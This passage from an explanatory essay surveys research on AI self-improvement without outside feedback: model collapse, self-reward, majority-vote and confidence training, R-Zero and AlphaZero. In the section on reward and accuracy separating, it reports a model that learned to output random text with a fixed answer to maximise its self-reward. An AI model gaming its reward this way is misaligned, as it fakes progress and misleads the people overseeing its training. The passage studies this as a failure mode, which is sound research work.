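
A system is in more trouble if its model of the world also tells it how well it is doing. Suppose the room's controller loses its thermometer and uses a model to predict the temperature instead. The model is right about everything except the sun, whose effect it puts at 0.7 when the true value is 1. The controller brings the predicted error to zero by setting u = −0.7, and the real room settles at

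x = −0.7 + 1 = 0.3 degrees too warm.

A higher gain or an integrator would not help, because both respond to the predicted error, which is already zero. If the plant were unstable, the real error would keep growing while the predicted error stayed at zero. A single thermometer reading would reveal the real error, and if the sun's effect were the only unknown, that reading of 0.3 would also be enough to correct it.

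That calculation is exact for the room, and the same thing could happen to an AI that practises on simulated users. If the simulation overestimates how much people like long answers, the AI could learn to please its simulated users perfectly while its answers became too long for real ones. More practice on the same simulation would never reveal the mistake.

An internal model can replace external feedback if it is exact. For example, a chess program's copy of the rules is a complete model of which moves are legal and which positions are checkmate, so a checkmate in its simulated games is also a checkmate on a real board.

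## What happens when a model is trained only to imitate its own output?

A model that learns to copy its own output perfectly doesn't change. In practice it learns from a limited number of samples, and over many generations the sampling errors make its output less varied. This loss of variety is the simplest form of model collapse. Keeping the original data or adding outside data prevents most of the damage, even if that data is a shrinking share of the total.

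### Perfect imitation

Language models usually learn by minimising log-loss, their average −log₂ penalty for predicting the next piece of text. Suppose an old model produces outputs with probabilities Q, and a successor with probabilities R trains on those outputs. Zenil and colleagues write the successor's average loss as

E[−log R(X)] = H(Q) + D(Q‖R), with X drawn from Q.

The entropy H(Q) is fixed. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(Q‖R), is the average extra loss from predicting Q's outputs with R instead of Q. It is never negative and is zero only when R = Q, so the best successor is an exact copy of Q.

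Suppose that when someone asks for the capital of Australia, the old model answers "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" 30%. An exact copy would have a loss of 0.88 bits. A successor that answered "Canberra" 90% of the time would be right more often, but its loss would be 1.10 bits, so training would push it back towards 70%.

Imitation therefore doesn't push a model toward better answers, and any gain has to come from another part of the process, possibly the sampling settings. At a temperature of 0.5, the old model would answer "Canberra" 84% of the time, and the successor would learn that figure instead. In the Apple experiment, models became better at programming by training on their own unchecked solutions, but this may not be an exception, because people chose the sampling settings.

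### Copying from a limited sample

The equation assumes an unlimited number of samples. Zenil and colleagues also consider a learner that draws N outputs from the old model and adopts their frequencies as its new probabilities. They measure diversity as the chance that two outputs differ:

V = 1 − Σ pᵢ²,

where pᵢ is the probability of output i. For the question about Australia, V is 0.42.

Now pick two outputs at random from the sample, allowing the same one twice. With probability 1/N, both picks are the same output, so they can't differ. Otherwise they are two independent draws from the old model, which differ with probability V. On average, then,

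V in the next generation = (1 − 1/N) × V.

With N = 100 samples per generation, diversity falls by an average of 1% each generation, leaving about 37% after 100 generations. With N = 10,000, about 99% would be left. Limited sampling is therefore one cause of the information loss that Generative Containment allows.

Rare outputs disappear first. If the model trains on 100 of its own samples each round, an output with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a 90% chance of being absent from the first round's samples, and once absent, it can never come back. Outputs keep disappearing this way until only one is left.

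Sampling errors are random, so on average they don't favour right answers or wrong ones. In the example, the process has a 70% chance of ending with a model that always answers "Canberra" and a 30% chance of ending with one that always answers "Sydney". The expected accuracy stays at 70%.

In control theory terms, the copying process has a growth factor of 1. Errors neither grow nor fade by themselves, so each generation's random errors add to those of earlier generations.

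Biologists use the same mathematics, known as the Wright–Fisher model, to describe how rare genes disappear from small populations by chance. *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* made this connection in 2024. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) then tested how closely real networks follow the model. Two networks that generated sequences lost diversity more slowly than it predicts, because they gave some probability to items missing from their training data. A network that drew handwritten digits lost diversity faster, because it favoured the most common shapes. It began with 30 kinds of digit and was drawing only one within 15 generations.

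### Replacing data or keeping it

The best-known experiment comes from Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. This reduced its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34. They then used the model to generate a 64-token continuation of each 64-token passage in the articles, and trained the next generation on these continuations.

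When later training sets contained no original text, the models lost some performance, which the paper gives as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". They also began to produce strange text. For example, the ninth generation continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. Performance fell only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, although these models trained for ten passes through the data instead of five.

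The experiment was not a pure test of self-imitation. Every generation's text continued real passages, which kept supplying some outside information. The models also generated text with beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation instead of choosing words at random. This probably made the training text narrower than the model's own distribution from the start, which may have caused part of the collapse.

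In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained language models from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each generation wrote a new collection of the same size, which either replaced the earlier stories in the training data or was added to them. The table gives the smallest model's loss (prediction error) on test stories.

| Training data | Generation 1 | Generation 4 | Generation 10 |
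|---|---|---|---|
| New stories replace old ones | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Same, with stories written at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| New stories replace old ones, but the collection grows | 1.82 | 2.18 | Not tested |
| New stories join old ones | 1.82 | 1.74 | Not tested |

The fourth generation had the same amount of training data in the last two rows, so the difference between them comes from keeping the older stories, including the originals. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the originals, so this result is evidence against the popular claim that only human data can prevent collapse.

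The fall from 1.82 to 1.74 is weak evidence of self-improvement, because the fourth model trained on four times as much text as the first, and the first had probably not trained for long enough. In a separate test on a fifth of the stories, three passes through the data instead of one reduced the first model's loss from 2.56 to 1.99.

Keeping the old data worked less well for images. A network trained on photographs of faces ended up drawing a single face when its new images replaced the old ones. When the new images were added to the old ones instead, the faces stayed varied, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear and the error still rose slowly.

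Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If c is the first model's average squared error, the error after n generations is:

| Training data | Error after n generations | Value at n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| New data replace old | c × n | 100c |
| New data replace old, but the dataset grows | c × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) | 5.2c |
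| New data join old | c × (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n²) | 1.63c |

In the last case, the data from generation i make up only 1/i of the dataset when they are added. This divides the effect of their noise by i and its contribution to the squared error by i². The total squared error therefore never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's, however many generations follow.

An error that stays below a limit can still be larger than it was at the start. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that accumulating synthetic data produces a worse final model than training on real data alone. Accumulation also takes more computation with each generation. In *Collapse or Thrive*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) kept all the data but trained each generation on a fixed-size subset, and performance declined slowly.

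### Why researchers disagree about collapse

Part of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit and the loss of rare data. In one earlier experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

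Schaeffer and colleagues also estimate that, in the simple sampling model, the expected number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the original data. Public text amounts to about a quadrillion tokens, so by this estimate developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues expect some rare content to disappear much sooner.

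Keeping the original data does not always prevent collapse. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, study models whose parameters are chosen to make all the accumulated data most probable. If small changes in the parameters have smooth, limited effects, and each generation has enough samples, every model is likely to stay close to the true distribution even as the share of real data tends to zero. The number of samples needed grows only slowly with the number of generations. But they construct families of distributions for which the first model is excellent and the second has a substantial chance of being bad, even with the original data kept. They think neural networks mostly meet the conditions for stability, at least approximately.

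Strong model collapse, a result that seems to point the other way, concerns persistent bias in the data, which is a different problem from the gradual loss of diversity through copying. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), the result proves that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Barzilai and Shamir explain that this proof covers a single round of training in which some of the labels come from a bad source. If those labels share the same mistakes, adding more of them won't average the mistakes out.

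### A shrinking share of outside data

Researchers often say that training stays stable only if a large enough share of the data is real. For example, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that an "adequately high ratio of real data" is critical. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that such a condition is sufficient for stability but not necessary.

Zenil and colleagues show why with a simple model. P is the correct distribution, Qₜ is the model's distribution at round t, and αₜ is the weight of outside data in that round:

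Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ.

Each round multiplies the remaining error, Qₜ − P, by 1 − αₜ. The fraction of the initial error left after t rounds is therefore

βₜ = (1 − α₀)(1 − α₁) … (1 − αₜ₋₁).

| Outside weight αₜ | Error left after 9 rounds | After 99 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 39% | 0.003% | 0 |
| 1/(t + 2) | 10% | 1% | 0 |
| 1/(t + 2)² | 55% | 50.5% | 50% |

The weight tends to zero in both of the last two rows, but the error tends to zero only in the second row. There the product is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which cancels to 1/(t + 1). The sum of the weights grows without bound in the second row but reaches only about 0.64 in the third. Eliminating the error therefore depends on the total amount of correction and doesn't require a fixed share of outside data.

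The weight 1/(t + 2) results from keeping all earlier data and adding one equal-sized batch of correct data per round. After 99 rounds, the model's distribution is an average of 99 correct batches and the original, faulty one. Each new batch is a smaller share of the data only because the total has grown.

In this model, P stays the same. If P instead changes after 99 rounds, halving the new error takes another 100 rounds with a weight of 1/(t + 2), but only seven with a constant weight of 10%. A constant weight can therefore be useful when P keeps changing.

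The calculation also ignores sampling errors. Zenil and colleagues show that the error still vanishes if the cumulative weight and the number of outside samples per round both grow without limit. For example, with a weight of 1/(t + 2) and (t + 2)² samples per round, the number of outside samples rises from two in the first round to about 100 in the hundredth. The hundredth round uses about 10,000 samples in total, so the outside share has fallen to about 1%.

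Gilestro reaches a similar conclusion about diversity. If each generation includes m outside samples among a much larger number of inherited ones, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of the outside source's diversity. One outside sample per generation preserves two thirds of the diversity and ten preserve 95%, however large the rest of the dataset is. Preserving rare items takes many more outside samples. An item that appears once in 10,000 real samples has only a 63% chance of appearing in a generation's outside samples, even if there are 10,000 of them.

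These figures come from a simplified simulation that copies frequencies exactly. The network that drew digits needed about 10% real data to keep all 30 kinds, while about 5% was enough to keep 95% of the diversity in the simulation.

### Imitation with and without selection

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes model collapse as an obstacle to recursive self-improvement that would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself. That claim is too broad, because the collapse results above concern models that imitate their predecessors' output without selecting the better parts of it.

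The same copying process can improve the model if its answers are filtered first. Suppose a filter discards half of the answers that say "Sydney" before each round of training. The odds in favour of "Canberra" double each time, so accuracy rises from 70% to 82%, then 90%, then 95%. Diversity also falls towards zero, but nothing useful is lost because the question has only one right answer. In story-writing, a similar loss could be a serious fault.

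If a bad filter instead discards half of the "Canberra" answers, accuracy falls to 54%, then 37%, then 23%. Sampling errors alone would usually reduce it more slowly. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites research in which biased selection accelerated collapse.

Practical self-improvement methods usually select which data to train on. Yang and colleagues treat this selection as a separate stage between acquiring data and training on it. In *Escaping Collapse* (Amin et al., 2025), focusing a small labelling effort on the most difficult examples improves performance more than spreading it evenly.

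The collapse experiments can't show whether a model could use its own judgement to do the selecting. One of Gilestro's simulations shows one way this could fail. Sixty agents evolved for 80 generations, scored only on how far they agreed with one another, and converged on a poor solution. Gilestro acknowledges that rewarding agreement is bound to produce it, so the result doesn't rule out better forms of self-judgement.

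## Can a model improve by using its own judgement as the reward?

A model can improve by rewarding itself if its judgement favours right answers over wrong ones. Language models have made large gains in mathematics this way without being told which answers were correct. The gains usually level off, and they seem to come mostly from abilities the models already had. If training goes on too long, accuracy can fall while the reward the model gives itself keeps rising.

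### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, explain how this can happen without violating the data-processing inequality. They start from the observation that a model is often better at recognising a good response than at producing one. They define a self-reward as any score that the model gives to a response y to a question x without outside information. In these terms, sharpening means shifting the model's probability towards responses with a higher self-reward. The simplest self-reward is

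r(y|x) = log π(y|x),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the whole response.

A model can miss its most probable response because it generates one token at a time. Suppose it starts with "Let" 60% of the time and "Since" 40% of the time. After "Let" it has three equally likely ways to continue, so each full response has a probability of 20%. After "Since" it has only one, so that response has a probability of 40%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, starts with "Let" and produces a 20% response instead of the more probable one that starts with "Since".

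Scoring a given response is easy, but finding the most probable one can take an impractical amount of computation. Sharpening therefore makes it easier to access information the model already has.

A common method is best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N responses to a question, scores each with the self-reward and keeps the highest-scoring one. A developer can then train the model on the kept responses from many questions, so that it learns to give such responses on the first attempt.

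This works only if good responses appear in the samples. Huang and colleagues call this coverage and measure it by the average of 1/π(y\*|x), where y\* is the most probable response. Fifty samples will include y\* 92% of the time if its probability is 5%, but only 5% of the time if its probability is 0.1%. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads their probabilities needs samples in proportion to this average. Methods that actively explore unusual responses can sometimes do better.

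These proofs concern whether the model learns to give the response it rates highest, not whether that response is correct. Huang and colleagues tested correctness with seven models on six tasks, including mathematics, logic and university science. With up to 50 samples per question, best-of-N beat ordinary random sampling for every pair of model and task. The results against greedy decoding were mixed, but at least one model improved on each task.

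Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 samples, and more samples sometimes reduced accuracy. In some cases the model was too weak for its probabilities to be a good guide. In others the method favoured short responses, which leave out useful reasoning but tend to be more probable because they have fewer tokens.

Training on the winners raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, by 19% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 2% on GSM8K, a set of school problems. These are relative gains over the original model with greedy decoding. They are probably somewhat inflated, because Huang and colleagues trained only on pairs of model and problem set where best-of-N had looked promising, and they reported the best version from each training run, which can't be identified without the true answers.

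### How a majority vote can help or harm

If a question has a short final answer, a model can answer it many times and treat the most common answer as correct. Suppose it gives the right answer 60% of the time and each of two wrong answers 20% of the time. If ties are broken at random, the right answer wins a vote among five attempts 77% of the time and a vote among 64 attempts more than 99.9% of the time.

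The table shows what happens when the model learns to copy the winners of five-attempt votes and repeats the process. It also shows the reverse case, where one wrong answer starts at 60% and the right answer at 20%.

| Rounds of training | Accuracy if the right answer starts at 60% | Accuracy if the right answer starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% |
| 1 | 77% | 12% |
| 2 | 94% | 3% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.05% |

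*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a general version of this result. Rewarding agreement with the majority drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

Both effects can occur in the same training run. Suppose a test has 70 questions of the first kind and 30 of the second. Average accuracy starts at 48% and rises towards 70%, so the model improves overall. But 20 attempts at one of the 30 harder questions would almost certainly have included a right answer before training, and would almost certainly include none afterwards.

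The votes alone do not show which questions have a wrong majority answer. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes majorities that are wrong through bad luck in a small sample from those that are wrong because the model's most common answer really is wrong. More attempts reduce the first kind of error, but in general only outside supervision can reveal the second, so in control theory terms it is unobservable from the votes.

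### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model's judgement can help it. They ask a model to answer questions and then to assess its own answers. The generation-verification gap is

gap = accuracy of the answers after selection − accuracy of all the answers.

Suppose a model is right half the time, and it accepts 80% of its right answers but only 40% of its wrong ones. Two thirds of the accepted answers are then right, compared with half of all its answers, so the gap is about 17 percentage points. If it accepted right and wrong answers equally often, the gap would be zero, and training on the accepted answers would provide no information about which are correct.

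Song and colleagues measured the gap for several families of models. In mathematics, the smallest models had almost no gap, or a negative one, even when they answered some questions correctly. With some methods of judging answers, the gap as a share of the possible improvement grew steadily with the computation used to pretrain the model.

The type of question mattered too. The next table gives results for three sizes of Qwen-2, an open model from Alibaba, on factual questions and on 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. The gaps are in percentage points.

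| Parameters | Factual accuracy | Factual gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.04 | 0.6% | 0.04 |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.79 | 2.1% | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.28 | 8.8% | 16.99 |

A model that reasons well enough can find an error in a Sudoku grid by applying the rules, but it can't check the year a bridge opened unless it already knows the year. This fits the earlier distinction between conclusions a system can compute and facts it has to receive.

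On this account, self-improvement stops when the gap closes. Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of answering, judging and training with four sizes of Qwen-1.5 on GSM8K. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it lasted no longer in the larger models than in the smaller ones. Some of the first round's gain came simply from learning the required answer format.

The models' answers also became less varied. After several rounds, the models were more likely to be right on the first attempt but less likely to produce any right answer in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise rare correct answers, as with the 30 harder questions above.

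### Predicting when the gains stop

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics through Solver-Verifier Gap*, try to predict the whole course of training. They measure the solver by the uncertainty of the model's ordinary responses, Uₛ, and the verifier by the uncertainty of the responses that it selects as best, Uᵥ. Uncertainty here is the average negative log-probability of the responses, and lower values count as better. They assume that the difference between the two, G = Uₛ − Uᵥ, drives both down:

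dUₛ/dt = −α(kG − b)

dUᵥ/dt = −β(kG − b).

The constants α and β set how fast the solver and verifier improve, with α greater than β, while k and b describe how strongly the gap drives them. It follows that

G(t) = b/k + (G₀ − b/k)e^(−k(α−β)t),

where G₀ is the starting gap. The gap closes quickly at first and then ever more slowly, and if b is above zero it never closes completely.

For example, let b = 0, α = 3 and β = 1, and suppose the solver starts at 100 and the verifier at 70. The solver improves three times as fast as the verifier, so they meet at 55. If the verifier had started at 60, they would have met at 40. Starting with a better verifier therefore produces a better final model.

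Sun and colleagues trained several small models for ten rounds and found that the models' uncertainty closely followed curves of this shape. Phi-4-mini's accuracy on the training questions rose from 30% to 45% on MATH and from 73% to 89% on GSM8K. A model that had already been through reinforcement learning improved much more slowly than one at an earlier stage of training.

The good fit is limited evidence for the theory, because many processes that level off follow roughly exponential curves. The equations also describe uncertainty rather than accuracy, and a model can have no uncertainty while always giving the same wrong answer.

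### Rewards from majority votes

Label-free reinforcement learning calculates rewards without using the correct answers. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on the test questions themselves. The model answers each question 64 times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which was trained on each test separately.

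| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% |

On MATH-500, the improvement was close to that from reinforcement learning with the true answers to the same questions. A smaller model's average accuracy on AMC ended more than 20 points above that of its original majority votes. This could not happen in the example with 70 easier and 30 harder questions, because the model there learns each answer separately. In real training, practice on one question can improve the answers to others, making later votes more accurate.

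Some of these gains may have little to do with mathematics. Before this training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems right and 22% of the hardest, so something other than difficulty was probably lowering its scores, such as failing to finish or to state an answer clearly. Training raised these scores to 71% and 39%, and the responses became much shorter. But DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which already had extensive training in reasoning, also improved, from 52% to 69% on AIME 2024.

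Zuo and colleagues also try to explain why the method works when many votes are wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the questions, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Suppose the right answer to a question is 7, and ten attempts give three 5s, one 7 and six other numbers. The vote picks 5, so the 5s and the 7 get the wrong rewards. The other six answers correctly get zero, so six of the ten rewards are correct.

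I don't think this explains much. When the vote is wrong, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer, so training pushes the model towards the error. Skills the model learns from questions with correct votes may outweigh this, but the reward figures do not show that they do. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is unsettled when label-free training works. Its survey of earlier research adds that some gains may come from test questions already in a model's original training data, or from rewards unrelated to correctness.

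### Rewards from confidence

A model can also use its confidence as the reward, without comparing answers. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) do this with a method called Intuitor in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. For each token in a response, Intuitor measures how far the model's probabilities p for that token are from a uniform distribution U, in which every token is equally likely. The reward is the average of this measure, D(U‖p), over the response. With a vocabulary of two words, probabilities of 50% and 50% score 0 bits, while 90% and 10% score 0.74 bits.

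Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 MATH problems with three different rewards. GSM8K and MATH500 test mathematics, while LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 9.3% |
| Match with the true answer | 82.6% | 63.6% | 8.5% |
| Match with the majority answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 8.6% |
| Confidence | 79.2% | 61.2% | 15.3% |

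In mathematics, rewarding the model using the true answers worked little better than using its own votes. Rewarding confidence was slightly less effective in mathematics, but it also improved the model's programming, which was not part of the training. Zhao and colleagues think the model learned to write more detailed reasoning because this made it more confident in what followed.

The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 0.2% to 71% on GSM8K. Before training, it tended to produce repetitive text. Training probably brought out mathematical ability it already had, since it is unlikely to have learned most of school mathematics from its own confidence.

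Rewarding confidence has the same weakness as voting, since a model can be confident and wrong. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) questions whether rewarding average confidence can keep improving a model, and proposes using confidence more selectively.

### When the reward and accuracy separate

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for longer with majority-vote rewards, using three sets of problems, and tested it on separate competition questions. At first it improved about as fast as a model trained with the true answers. It matched that model's best score when trained on two of the sets, and roughly doubled its original accuracy with each of the three.

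On DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the self-reward jumped. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this earns the maximum reward, because a model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score without doing the intended task.

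Training with the true answers kept improving the model past this point. Shafayat and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they trained with majority votes for more than two passes through the MATH problems. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines in three other Qwen models trained with majority votes, and more stable results from a method that also uses rephrased questions.

A developer can watch for some warning signs without knowing the true answers. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how dominant the leading answer to each question is and how often it changes. These measures can show that a vote is unstable, but not whether a stable vote is correct.

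### R-Zero and a fifteen-round experiment

In R-Zero, the model also writes the questions. A Questioner sets problems for a Solver, and the Solver's most common answer serves as the correct one. If a fraction p of the Solver's answers agree with it, the Questioner's reward is

1 − 2|p − 1/2|,

with a penalty for repetitive questions. The reward is highest when half of the answers agree, which favours questions that are neither too easy nor too hard. But a majority answer with only half the votes is also less reliable than one on which every attempt agrees.

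In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Chenxu Wang and colleagues ran R-Zero and several other methods on Qwen3-4B-Base. R-Zero raised the model's average score on seven mathematics tests from 42.6% to 48.9%, although its score on AIME 2025 fell from 6.4% to 4.1%.

The paper's best-known experiment follows Qwen3-4B-Base through 15 rounds of training on MATH. The main text describes it as a run of R-Zero. According to the appendices, however, it was a simpler loop that marked answers against the true ones. The results were:

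| Round | Accuracy on one attempt | At least one right in eight attempts | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Accuracy peaked at round 4. The paper says the decline began at round 9, but accuracy had already fallen almost five points at round 8. In a separate 15-round run, R-Zero peaked at 48.7% in round 9 and ended at 44.3%.

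If the appendices are right, a lack of outside feedback cannot fully explain the decline in the simpler loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to repetition. In each round, they trained a small language model on the previous round's text and measured how much harder the new text was to predict, a difference they call learnable information gain. It reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked, and then stayed close to zero.

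This quantity differs from the mutual information in the data-processing inequality. It measures whether the text is new, not whether it is correct, so a round of new but nonsensical text would score highly. It was still a useful warning. Their method, ATRI, uses it to favour unfamiliar examples and to stop training when the gain stays below a tenth of its first value for two rounds. ATRI averaged 53.6% on the seven mathematics tests.

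They also applied the stopping rule alone to six existing methods. The versions it selected averaged 46.3% on MATH, compared with 39.0% after all 15 rounds and 47.1% for each method's best version. So a system can sometimes detect, without seeing any true answers, that further training is likely to harm it.

### Self-correction without training

A model can also use its judgement to revise a single answer, without outside feedback or changes to its weights. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that language models often did no better, and sometimes did worse, after reviewing their own answers to reasoning problems. Some earlier studies had reported improvements, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising.

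Reviewing its own answers can make a model less accurate even if it corrects many of its mistakes. Suppose it is right 80% of the time, and a review corrects 30% of its wrong answers but makes 10% of its right ones wrong. It gains 6 points and loses 8, so accuracy falls to 78%. A model that is right 95% of the time has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to lose. If a review still corrected 30% of its wrong answers, it would have to make fewer than about 1.6% of the right ones wrong to improve accuracy.

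The 2023 results do not rule out self-correction, and GPT-4 did improve in the CyberCorrect experiment described earlier. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 often check and revise their work in a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Zuo and colleagues attribute DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning to outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. A model like this can correct itself without outside feedback, but it learned to do so partly from outside feedback during training.

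### What still comes from outside

All of these training runs used information from outside the model. In most of them, people wrote the questions, which carry information even without the answers. People who write competition problems, for example, make sure that each one has a definite answer. In test-time reinforcement learning, the model even practises on the exact questions it will face in the test. R-Zero's Questioner writes its own questions, but people designed its starting prompt, its reward and the rule that filters out unsuitable questions.

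People also choose the training settings. Zuo and colleagues describe runs on AIME 2024 that failed because the temperature or the number of questions per training step was unsuitable. If people use test scores to pick better settings, they add information about the true answers to the training process.

Choosing when to stop can matter just as much. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of questions with known answers to find the point just before collapse. Choosing one of 15 saved versions of a model adds at most 3.9 bits of information. In the simpler loop on Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy was 43% or 29% depending on that choice.

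## Do game rules, proof checkers and program tests count as external feedback?

Game rules, proof checkers and program tests are external to a learner in that something other than its weights computes them, and the learner usually can't alter them. But most of them supply little or no new information about the world. A sealed computer can therefore contain all the correction a learner needs to get better at chess or mathematics, though training can still go wrong even when every correction is accurate.

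The table applies the three meanings of "external" to some common signals.

| Signal | New information about the world | Beyond the learner's control | Computed outside its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess rules scoring a finished game | No | Yes | Yes |
| Python running a program | A little | Yes | Yes |
| Proof checker | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tests that people wrote for a program | Yes, about what they want | Only if the learner can't edit them | Yes |
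| The model's own confidence | No | No | No |

### AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of each game but no human games to learn from. It started with random weights and repeated four steps:

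1. A neural network looks at a position and returns a probability p for each move. It also estimates the result, v, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.
2. A search program runs 800 simulations of how the game might continue. It favours moves that it has rarely tried, that the network considers likely or that have led to good positions. The number of simulations that try each move determines a second set of probabilities, π.
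3. AlphaZero uses π to choose moves for both sides until the game ends. The rules then determine the result z, which is −1, 0 or 1.
4. Training moves p towards π and v towards z.

Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where the sum covers the possible moves. Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 5% and estimates the result at −0.5. The search finds that the sacrifice forces checkmate and gives it 90%, and AlphaZero plays it and wins. Training then raises the network's 5% towards 90%. The error in its estimate of the result is (1 + 0.5)² = 2.25, so training also raises that estimate towards 1.

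The search matters because the network plays much better with it than alone. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured the difference in AlphaGo Zero, an earlier program that played only Go. On the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games, the network scored 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. The network therefore always had a stronger player to imitate, which a model that trains on its own unfiltered output lacks.

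But the search relies on the network to judge unfinished positions, and at first those judgements are random. Only the rules determine which finished games are wins. If a programmer swapped the scores for winning and losing, the same network and search would learn to get checkmated. DeepMind (2017) described AlphaGo Zero as learning from the strongest player in the world, "AlphaGo itself", which is a fair description of where its moves came from but leaves out the rules that determined who won.

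AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. The fully trained version played Stockfish in a 100-game match, winning 28 games, drawing 72 and losing none. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in training. An observer with unlimited computing power who knew the rules, the program and its random numbers would have learned nothing from those games, because they followed from what the observer already knew. The games still helped the network by making accessible to it what the rules already implied.

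AlphaGo Zero did not need human examples to learn Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a second network to predict expert players' moves. That network predicted the moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting to learn.

AlphaGo Zero also tested each new version against the best one so far and adopted it only if it won at least 55% of their games. AlphaZero dropped this test and still improved, so the corrections from search and game results were enough without it.

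### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests a similar approach with language models. One model writes programming exercises and solves them, and running the code in Python gives the correct answers.

The model writes a program and an input for it. Python runs the program twice and accepts the pair as an exercise only if the program runs without errors, avoids certain risky software packages and gives the same output both times. For example, a program might reverse a word and put its length at the end, so that "cat" becomes "tac3". The model then tries to predict the output from the program and input, or to find an input that makes the program produce a given output. In a third type of exercise, it tries to write the program from a description and some examples of inputs and outputs.

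The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The exercise-writer's reward is one minus the solver's success rate, so an exercise that the solver gets right a quarter of the time earns 0.75 and one that it always gets right earns nothing. As an exception to the formula, an exercise that the solver never gets right also earns nothing.

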